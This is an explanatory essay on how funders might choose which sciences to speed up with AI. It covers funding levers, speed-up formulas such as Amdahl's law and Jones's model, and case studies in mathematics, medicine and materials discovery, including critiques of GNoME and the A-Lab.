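# Choosing which sciences to speed up with AI

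## What it means to speed up a science on purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some sciences far more than others. A computer can check many mathematical proofs soon after a program writes them, but a biologist who gets a promising idea from the same program still has to test it on cells, which take time to grow. Governments, companies and foundations widen or narrow such gaps when they pay for data, computing power, laboratory equipment and staff in the fields they favour. Choosing which sciences to speed up with AI means deciding how to divide those resources. The decision depends on estimates of how much AI can speed up a field, on the value of getting results sooner, and sometimes on a view of which results should come before others.

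Favouring one field leaves less money and computing time for others. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) directs up to £137 million mainly towards five fields because, in the government's view, Britain cannot lead in every field. One scheme in the plan gives selected projects up to 1.4 million hours of AI chip time within two weeks, about 80% of the available capacity, so a cancer group and a fusion group could not both have that much in the same fortnight.

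### Three ways AI enters research

Specialised prediction models learn from one kind of data to answer one kind of question. The best known is AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of chemical units. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that working out one such shape by experiment costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. In July 2021, AlphaFold2 gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost at once.

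A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, writing code and analysing data. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice, describes two, including Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Its developers used it to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Thirty experts assessed the proposals, and three of the five drugs the team then tested acted against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026). People chose which proposals to test, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the agent's work. Drugs that act against cells in the laboratory may still fail in patients.

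In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one that the company set up with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The language model GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures for making protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but it acknowledges that the work covered only one protein and one production system, and that people still handled reagents and improved the protocol. Most such laboratories are not fully autonomous. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) visits a materials laboratory in Berkeley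 where a rack that jams at night triggers an alert to a sleeping graduate student.

A prediction model can replace a measurement, an AI agent mostly supplies ideas and analysis, and an autonomous laboratory runs tests. How much each one helps depends on the bottleneck, the slowest stage of research, which limits the overall pace. Often the bottleneck is verification, which means checking by proof, computation or experiment that a proposed result is correct. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The result is uneven acceleration, in which AI speeds up some fields or stages of research much more than others.

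### Acceleration that would have come anyway

From here on, field acceleration means that results in a scientific field arrive sooner than they would have without a given change, such as AI in general or one ministry's programme. Suppose chemists with today's tools would find a certain catalyst in 2040, better general-purpose AI brings the date forward to 2034, and a government programme brings it forward again to 2033. The field has gained seven years, but six of them come from AI that others developed, and the government cannot claim credit for those. The programme's counterfactual acceleration, the part that would not have happened without it, is one year.

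Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimates how much sooner a deliberate effort could produce an AI application than the market would. It argues that a gain of decades is hard to imagine, because markets will develop valuable applications not long after they become feasible. For the most obviously profitable applications, the gain may be weeks or a few months. It may be many months or even years where profits are poor, the application is hard to envision, or something other than AI stands in the way. These estimates are judgements unsupported by measurements. They concern applications that reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as forecasting tools, and whole sciences may behave differently.

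Funders of science may have considerable influence over which projects researchers propose, because researchers propose what they expect someone to pay for. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science* describes researchers asking which dataset they could build with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, and never asking which dataset would transform their field regardless of cost. If that is right, a funder who invites bigger proposals will get ideas that would otherwise not exist.

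Speeding up one application is also much easier than speeding up the field around it, as AlphaFold shows. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before 2021, though they used the predictions as starting templates when turning X-ray data into a structure. Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with those that did. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by more than 35% by 2024, as NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises. Early drug research on the same proteins showed no increase, though the data are noisy and three years is a short time in pharmaceuticals.

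Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favourable analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. The lab did the work on commission, and its *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges DeepMind's support. The two findings need not conflict, because the 40% figure describes AlphaFold users, while Hill and Stein counted the whole field. Hill and Stein also cite separate research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the users' advantage may predate the tool. The studies are closer on applied results, where Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on patents and clinical work moderate and mixed.

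### The levers, moved into a laboratory

Forethought groups the ways of speeding up an AI application under four headings: data (including ways of scoring results), added software and training, computing power, and barriers unrelated to AI. Forethought had mostly software in mind. The list carries over to experimental science fairly well, but the costs are divided differently among the four headings.

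**Datasets.** Building a dataset in a laboratory science mostly means paying people to measure things and record the measurements in the same way. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and held 172,816 experimental structures by 2020. *A new golden age of discovery*, a DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), attributes the archive's quality to journals that made authors deposit their structures before publication and to professional curators who set the standards. The UK government argues that materials science and neuroscience have no AlphaFold because they have no such archive. Protein folding also offered an unusually clear target, so the lack of an archive is probably not the whole explanation. The argument does explain why the government put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug molecules attach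 to proteins. The government also plans pilots to collect failed experiments. These are rarely published, and a model trained only on successful experiments will overestimate how often chemistry experiments succeed.

**Ways of scoring results.** A good test gives developers a target and can give a learning system its training signal. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Such a contest needs a steady supply of new experiments, which take laboratory time. Bad scoring can mislead. DeepMind's weather forecasting researchers found that vague predictions of rain over a wide area lost fewer points than a sharp prediction of a storm slightly out of place. No single researcher can decide how a whole community will measure progress, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so setting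 the measure is a natural job for a funder.

Engineers can surround a general model with tools, checks and instructions, called scaffolding, or train it further on one kind of work. For a chemist, this means connecting the model to instruments and protocols. In the protein experiment, the team wrote checks that rejected any design the robots could not physically carry out. The record result came only after GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, and it then took three rounds over two months.

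**Computing power.** As AI systems do more of the research, Forethought expects decisions about where to use computing power to determine how fast each application advances. Extra capacity already seems to change what scientists study. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a newsletter essay from Republic of Science, cites work by Boudou and McKeon in which extra capacity let researchers take up newer and less popular topics. But where experiments are the bottleneck, more computing power mainly adds to the queue of untested ideas, and time on robots and microscopes is the resource to ration carefully.

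**Barriers unrelated to AI.** Under this heading, Forethought lists clumsy interfaces, lack of trust, missing companion technologies and slow adoption by institutions. DeepMind removed one such barrier when it worked with a European bioinformatics institute to build a searchable database of AlphaFold's predictions, so that biologists with few computing skills could use them. In drug research, a regulator may lack the means to judge evidence from a computer model of toxicity. There may also be a shortage of experts who know both AI and the science. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists such experts, data and computing power as the three inputs that specialised scientific models need. None of Forethought's four headings is specifically for such experts.

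### Why a head start shrinks, and when it still counts

Spending money on any of these levers puts a science ahead of where it would otherwise be, but that lead shrinks over time. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If they have not, a foundation's spending may replace money they would soon have spent, so progress returns to its old path once the foundation stops. Later AI may repeat the same work for almost nothing. Or the work may rest on a technique that becomes obsolete, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived.

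AI developers disagree about the value of specialised models, so anyone funding one has to consider whether it will become obsolete. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI has bet on general models for every task, while DeepMind has had success with specialised ones. If OpenAI is right, a funder who pays for a custom model of one narrow area of chemistry may find it obsolete within a couple of years.

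Forethought advises funders to look for work that markets reward poorly and that AI will automate slowly, which favors laboratory sciences over most others. It gives experiments on "biological time-scales" as an example. It also prefers good datasets to software built around one model. A cell line that needs three weeks to grow will need that long whichever model is current, and the measurements stay useful when the model changes.

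In November 2026 the UK government backed Potential Sciences, a company whose model for designing chemicals relies on the laws of physics instead of past experimental data. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* says the approach could make the necessary calculations 100 times cheaper. This is a promise in a press release, but if it holds, it will lower the value of some of the measurements the government is also paying OpenBind to make. A funder unsure which approach will work better can reasonably back both, as long as it doesn't add up the full gains from each.

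According to Forethought, a temporary lead can still be useful if the gain arrives at a crucial time or lasts long enough to compound, as when an early tool helps produce the data for a better one. The UK government's example of timing is the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. Researchers had a candidate within 63 days because others had already developed the technology for other diseases.

Timing matters most for defensive technologies, such as vaccines and detection systems, which reduce the harm that another technology can do. The period of exposure is the time between a danger becoming possible and a working defence being in place. If that period would have been ten months, for example, having the defence three months earlier cuts it to seven, even if companies would have caught up by the following year. Differential technology development is the policy of trying to make technologies that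 reduce risk arrive before those that increase it. The policy is harder to apply to dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm, because speeding up the field may bring the danger forward along with the defence.

### Who chooses

Ministries publish their priorities when they choose which sciences to speed up. The UK government chose its five fields based on existing national strength, fit with its industrial strategy and opportunities to use AI.

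AI companies also choose which sciences to speed up, increasingly by doing the science themselves. Griffin and colleagues say that DeepMind looks for "root node problems", whose solution would open new branches of research, and then asks whether the problem suits AI, which means it has a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. The Economist suggests the companies may have another motive. They train their models on tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and unsolved mathematics supplies the hardest of these tasks. If so, the companies will keep advancing the fields where answers are easy to check whatever anyone else does, and public money added to those fields will do little to speed them up beyond what would have happened anyway.

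Foundations and charities tend to start from a cause. Johnson (2026) announced in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* that Google's philanthropic arm is giving $36 million to 17 organisations that work on climate and health. Cancer Grand Challenges, which Cancer Research UK and the US National Cancer Institute founded, is spending $10 million to build a research agent and test it with three cancer teams, whose members keep the final say over experiments. In practice, the categories of funder overlap. The state is putting £100 million into a planned British biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million between them, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*.

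Researchers have less money but more influence than this list suggests. An Oxford physicist told The Economist that she used a laptop and 15,000 examples to train a supernova detector, which didn't require a ministry to make astronomy a priority. Scientists can also choose not to speed up. Hill and Stein suggest that one reason experimental work continued unchanged after AlphaFold may be that expert structural biologists, many of them tenured, prefer to keep doing the science they trained for.

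## How much faster AI can make a field

To estimate how much AI can speed up a field, a funder needs to know how researchers in that field spend their time. Suppose a typical project takes ten years: four of reading, planning and analysis, and six in the laboratory. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis 20 times faster, those four years shrink to about ten weeks. The laboratory work still takes six years, so the whole project takes 6.2 years, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

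The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of research time that AI can speed up, and s is the factor by which it does so. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a system runs when engineers improve only part of it. 1 − f is the time that stays the same, and f/s is the time the accelerated work still takes. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

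The table applies the formula to two invented fields, as an illustration.

| | AI makes its share 20 times faster | AI's share takes no time at all | AI makes its share 20 times faster and the remaining work takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with f = 0.9 | 6.9 times | 10 times | 10.5 times |
| Field with f = 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |

In the field with f = 0.4, a perfect AI system speeds up research barely more than a good one, while halving the laboratory time nearly doubles the speed. A funder there may do better to spend on laboratory work than on AI, although halving six years of laboratory work could cost far more than any software.

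In the field with f = 0.9, work that AI can help with takes nine-tenths of the time at first, so it is better to start by improving the model. Once AI does that work more than nine times faster, it takes less time than the remaining tenth, and speeding up that tenth becomes more useful.

A serious weakness of the formula is that it treats the list of steps as fixed, when AI may change which steps are needed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI could help develop experiments on cells that answer questions which now require live animals. The project would then no longer need the animal study, a change that no value of s can represent.

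AI can also reduce the work in a step without removing the step. Griffin and colleagues describe AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that classifies 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter changes of one type in human DNA as likely harmful or likely harmless. Biologists can then focus their experiments on the changes most likely to cause disease. A funder who measures f from how people work today may therefore underestimate what AI can do.

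### When money can move to the slow steps

The economist Benjamin Jones generalizes the formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks carried out by a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, how fast the laboratory can make progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly weak tasks hold back the rest.

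Jones measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a number, θ, which sets the kind of average that combines the tasks. When θ = 1, it is an ordinary average, so great skill at one task makes up for weakness at another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, until at minus infinity only the weakest one matters. When θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in 2019. Jones reports that they found it below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which makes the simple formula a reasonable starting point for a typical field.

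Jones still gets higher figures than the simple formula because he lets the laboratory move its money around. Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. At θ = −1, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast, while the simple formula, with f read as a share of spending, gives at most 1.5 times. The larger figure is the square of the smaller because the laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 twice, once from a third of its work now costing nothing and again from spending the savings on everything else.

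This works where money buys speed, for example by paying for more technicians or a second microscope. Money can't make a cell divide faster, so for steps with a fixed duration the lower figure is the safer guide. Jones also points out that much research machinery, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, has little to do with AI. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and other equipment does the rest, infinitely good AI makes progress only 1.44 times faster.

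AI can speed up a field more by taking over more of its tasks than by getting better at the tasks it already does. Jones calculates how much faster progress could become if machines were infinitely good at everything they did and also took over some of the tasks that people do now. The rate of progress could rise at most fourfold if machines took over a quarter of those human tasks, about tenfold if they took over half, and 225-fold if they took over 90%. These upper limits assume a θ of −1 and a starting machine share of one third, but they show why small differences in what AI can do may produce very large differences between fields. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where almost all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

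The initial speedup may also be larger than the lasting one. If discoveries get harder as a field advances, faster progress uses up the easier ones sooner. Jones cites evidence of this pattern in economic growth and computer chips.

### AI as a way to choose the next experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model research as a search among combinations. A chemist who can include or leave out each of 30 components has more than a billion possible mixtures, too many to test. A predictive model estimates each mixture's probability of success, and the chemist tests them from most to least promising. The search ends when a mixture works or when the next one's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of testing it. If a success is worth £10 million and a test costs £100,000, for example, the chemist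 should stop when the probability falls below 1%.

Better predictions rank good candidates higher, so the chemist needs fewer tests to find one that works and is more likely to find one before giving up. If AI raises the success rate from one test in a hundred to one in five, the average number of tests needed for a success falls from a hundred to five. The laboratory stage becomes 20 times shorter, even though each test takes just as long. The simple formula misses this gain too if the funder assumes that AI can't shorten laboratory time.

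A later paper, *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), extends the model to four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Overall productivity is the product of the four stages' productivities, so if any one is close to zero, the total is too.

The model multiplies the stages together, so doubling any one of them doubles the output, which seems to allow larger gains than the bottleneck formula does. But the figures for questions, ideas and designs are chances of success, which cannot rise above 100%. A scientist who always has a good question and a good idea, and can run 50 tests a year, makes one discovery every two years if 1% of her designs work, and ten a year if 20% work. Once every design works, she makes 50 a year and can increase that only by testing faster.

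Some laboratories have already shifted effort towards checking. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Cavalli, who found that after AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions.

The 2023 paper also compares two ways of running tests. A laboratory that runs a hundred tests at once gets an answer quickly but pays for all hundred, even if the third works. A laboratory that runs them one at a time can stop at the first success, but this may take years if each test is slow. Faster tests therefore help the one-at-a-time laboratory most. Agrawal and colleagues see a possible case for public policy here, and point to government funding for autonomous laboratories, including one of the largest federal research grants in Canada's history.

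People disagree about how far AI will spread across the four stages. Agrawal and his fellow economists assume that people will still have to supply judgement for the next ten years or so, especially when choosing questions and in fields with little data. Amodei thinks of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods. A funder who agrees with Amodei will use a much higher f than one who agrees with the economists, even for the same laboratory.

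### Predicting which fields speed up first

Amodei suggests asking about each field's "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress it would get from extra intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

- the speed of the physical world, such as the time cells take to grow;
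- data, which particle physicists lack because accelerators produce so little of it;
- predictability, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to forecast far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people;
- the laws of physics.

Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. Under the simple formula, that would require AI to speed up at least 90% of research time. Amodei instead bases his prediction on the argument that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers would have made them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but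 took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example shows that a good idea can sit unused for decades. It is weaker evidence about how fast the next tool will arrive, because people remember the overlooked ideas that worked and forget the ones that failed. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer, though he calls his predictions guesses and is very sceptical of an even faster pace, such as 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones.

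The Institute for Progress (IFP) offers a shorter test in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of project proposals. It expects AI to speed up a field dramatically if researchers can easily put the field's knowledge into a form AI can process, quickly check solutions, and quickly put new capabilities to use. IFP already sees this in programming and in parts of mathematics, chemistry and biology, but much less in particle physics.

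DeepMind's criteria, described in the previous section, overlap with IFP's on data and clear measures of success. DeepMind also looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, because people do worst on those. Griffin and colleagues put the number of possible small-molecule drugs at more than 10^60. They also advise choosing problems that give partial results along the way, since a system that fails every time has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's list is better for choosing a problem and IFP's for choosing a field, because solving a problem helps only once someone can use the answer.

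Having a lot of data is not enough if the data are in the wrong form. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, write that a typical cancer genetics study might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients. Language models split text into small units, but nobody has found an equally clear way to split up combined measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules. Researchers also record data in different ways. In one project Channing and Ghosh describe, people spent 329.5 hours over six months reconciling nine files from a cancer imaging archive.

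Quick checks can also mislead if they cover only part of what scientists want to know. Channing and Ghosh give the example of a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately but had not learned the forces that move them. The model would pass a test of prediction but still be a poor guide to physics.

A funder can also use these predictors to decide where to wait. IFP says proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today but could suddenly become affordable as AI gets better at programming. It recommends developing ways to detect this change, and speeding up government purchasing in the meantime.

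### An attempt to measure potential

Jian Gao and Dashun Wang tried to measure these differences. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), a summary from their own business school, they used the titles and abstracts of nearly 75 million papers in 19 disciplines, published between 1960 and 2019. From each discipline they extracted verb-noun pairs that describe what its scientists do, such as "identify gene" in biology. They extracted similar pairs from AI papers and patents to describe what AI can do. The more a discipline's pairs overlapped with the AI pairs, the more they expected the discipline to benefit.

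By this measure, almost every discipline could benefit from AI, but the differences within disciplines were large. Tasks in biological systems research, which models living things on computers, were four times as likely to be affected by AI as tasks in some other parts of biology, such as horticulture and food science. A funder who ranks whole disciplines could easily miss this gap.

Gao and Wang also searched millions of university syllabuses for references to AI research. Only computer science, mathematics and engineering taught enough AI to match its potential benefit. In other fields, training researchers in AI may be the cheaper way to speed up the field. Kellogg Insight reports that work published jointly with computer scientists was growing faster than AI work that researchers in a discipline did on their own.

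The measure can't give a value for f. A pair of words counts the same whether the task takes an afternoon or three years, and a match does not mean that AI does the task well. The data also stop in 2019, before large language models became common in research. The results are more useful for deciding which subfields to study closely than for predicting how fast any of them will progress.

Studies of scientists' output measure something that has already happened, but it may not be progress. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. This may be because more productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The study also found that the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, so some of the extra papers may have covered topics that were already well studied.

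### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics should score near the top on all of these predictors. Its knowledge is written down, the number of possible proofs is vast, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians can use a new theorem without a factory or a regulator's approval.

Results in 2026 fit that expectation. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish among strong systems.

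The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 had 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. The corrections are too small to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they show that experts make mistakes even when writing problems designed to be checkable. Solving set problems with definite answers is also only part of what mathematicians do, since they have to decide which problems are worth solving.

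In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

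Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Agrawal and colleagues noted before these results that human reviewers also have to judge whether a proof is a worthwhile contribution. If one mathematician spent a week on each manuscript, reading all 722 would take almost 14 years. Finding proofs may now be so fast that reading them is the bottleneck, at least for work that nobody has formalised.

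Mathematics supports the predictors, but it is only one field, and AI companies have worked especially hard on it. They train their models on tasks with checkable answers, so quick checking both attracts investment and makes the research easier. A field with the same advantages but less attention from AI companies could move more slowly. AI research shares many of these advantages, since researchers can test many ideas by running code.

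### Animals, patients and time

Medicine does well on several of the same predictors because it has huge amounts of data and a vast number of possible drugs, but its results are slow to check. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and human studies often take years. A study of whether patients are alive after five years has to follow them for five years. Griffin and colleagues also expect AI to have more trouble speeding up work that involves human participants or monitoring a disease as it develops.

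AI may still shorten some trials indirectly, by finding better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. By a standard rule of statistics, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients, other things being equal. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, though researchers must still observe each one for just as long. This depends on AI finding drugs that work much better in people, and success against cells in a dish does not show that a drug will.

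Better candidates can also raise the number of successful drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. If each trial programme takes eight years and AI raises the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of programmes yields twice as many drugs, but each still takes eight years. Amodei's prediction for biology relies partly on this kind of gain, with many projects running in parallel. It could greatly help patients with many different diseases, but it helps much less when a country needs one particular vaccine before an outbreak spreads.

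Speeding up some fields requires shortening the testing itself, and so far governments have done more of that than AI has. IFP credits Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, with producing a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. The programme did it with purchase guarantees, coordination across government and simpler regulation.

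## Materials science and the wait for experiments

Materials science falls between mathematics and medicine in how long it takes to test an idea. A computer can estimate whether a crystal will be stable, and a lab can often make a sample in a furnace within a day. But a manufacturer may need years of testing before it trusts the new material in a battery or an aircraft.

A new material goes through five steps before it is used. Researchers predict a structure, usually by calculating its energy. They synthesise, or make, a sample and then characterise it, which means finding out what it contains and how it behaves. If the material looks useful, a manufacturer scales up production from grams to tonnes. The final step is qualification, the tests that convince customers and regulators that the material is reliable and safe enough for a particular job. AI has made prediction far faster, and robots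 guided by AI are speeding up synthesis. Characterisation has proved hard to automate reliably, and scale-up and qualification still depend mostly on factories and time.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

The best-known attempt at the prediction step is GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained the networks to predict a crystal's energy, using about 69,000 materials from a public database. The team generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and others by trying 100 random arrangements of the atoms in a chemical formula. The networks filtered out candidates they predicted to be unstable. The team checked the rest with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation that approximates the quantum mechanics of electrons, and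 added the results to the training data.

Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that DFT calculations confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. The average number of calculations needed to find one stable structure fell from more than 16 to about 1.25.

A crystal counts as stable here if it cannot lower its energy by separating into other known compounds of the same elements. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.0 units per atom, and a mixture of two known compounds with the same overall composition has −2.1. The candidate would tend to break down into the mixture, so it does not count as stable. Each new stable crystal therefore makes the test harder for others. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained stable once the team compared them with one another. Researchers had previously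 known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

Merchant and colleagues report that 736 GNoME structures match crystals that other researchers had made. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are realistic, but it doesn't show that GNoME sped up research, because those researchers made the crystals without its help.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for predictions that were credible, novel and useful, and found scant evidence of any that were all three. They picked ten entries at random from the published list and found a close relative of each in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large archive of known crystals. They also found that about 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram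 of actinium, so nobody is likely to build anything out of those compounds.

Many of the doubtful entries share a fault that comes from the DFT calculations, which describe crystals at absolute zero and assign each kind of atom its own fixed positions. At the temperatures chemists use to make most inorganic materials, similar atoms such as terbium and samarium would scatter at random over the same positions. A crystal that looks new in the calculation may therefore be a familiar one with its atoms artificially sorted into separate positions.

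Ten entries are a small sample, and Cheetham and Seshadri don't claim the whole list is worthless. They welcome a bigger stock of compounds in principle, because they think most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds that chemists already know. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could matter for batteries, but only by calculation. A funder should treat the 381,000 crystals as hypotheses, some of which are much better than others.

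### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to make powders of these hypothetical materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Language models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making each target. Robotic arms mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and ground up the product for X-ray diffraction. Machine-learning models then identified the crystals in the product from the pattern of scattered X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm chose a new recipe based on what had gone wrong.

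Most of the trouble came from interpreting the X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of them, often by overlooking a mixture of known compounds that fit the X-ray pattern better. They also thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with disordered atoms, the same problem Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. A separate computer check, in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found close geometric matches in the ICSD for all 43, two of them with the same composition.

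Leeman and colleagues argue that a good match between a pattern and a proposed new crystal is not enough, because different structures can produce the same pattern. Chemists should first try to explain the pattern with known compounds. A person can do this for one sample in an afternoon, but an autonomous laboratory has to do it for dozens of samples a day.

The Berkeley team replied in an *Author Correction* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2026) that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" rather than "novel" ones. The team reread the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. The team stands by 36 successes, considers four results inconclusive and has removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

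The two sides may disagree less about these 36 than it seems. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues would call many of the disordered versions known materials. The A-Lab could therefore have made most of its targets without discovering any new materials. But when Leeman and colleagues see only a mixture of known compounds, the two sides disagree about what the lab made.

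The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and only 30% produced their targets. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. The lab heated samples for only four hours. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. Longer heating might produce others, but each furnace would then handle fewer samples a day.

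### Robots with something simple to measure

An earlier robot, at the University of Liverpool, produced a result that was easier to check. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how it carried samples between ordinary laboratory instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days. The robot searched across ten variables for mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water, and the best one it found was six times as active as those the team started with.

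That is 86 experiments a day, compared with about 21 at the A-Lab, though the chemistry was different. More importantly, an instrument measured the hydrogen directly, so nobody had to interpret a complicated pattern to tell which mixture was better. The team was improving a catalyst, so it did not need to show that it had found a new compound.

Solar cells have the same advantage. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, describes two systems that Brabec and colleagues developed. One can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day. The other searched ten settings for making cells from perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well, and produced cells with efficiencies above 23%.

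These results suggest that a funder can most safely pay for robots to work on problems where an instrument can quickly measure the desired property. A laboratory that looks for new compounds also needs expert crystallographers or equally good software, either of which may become its bottleneck.

### From grams to products

The A-Lab makes several grams of a material at a time, enough to build a test device. A factory may need tonnes, made from cheaper ingredients with more impurities, and a reaction that works in a small crucible can fail in a large kiln.

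Qualification adds more waiting. If a battery cell must survive 2,000 cycles of charging and discharging, and each cycle takes four hours, the test lasts 333 days, however quickly a model found the material. Engineers can test many cells at once and use harsher conditions to age them faster. A model that predicts a cell's lifetime from its first hundred cycles could save months more if the buyer accepts the prediction.

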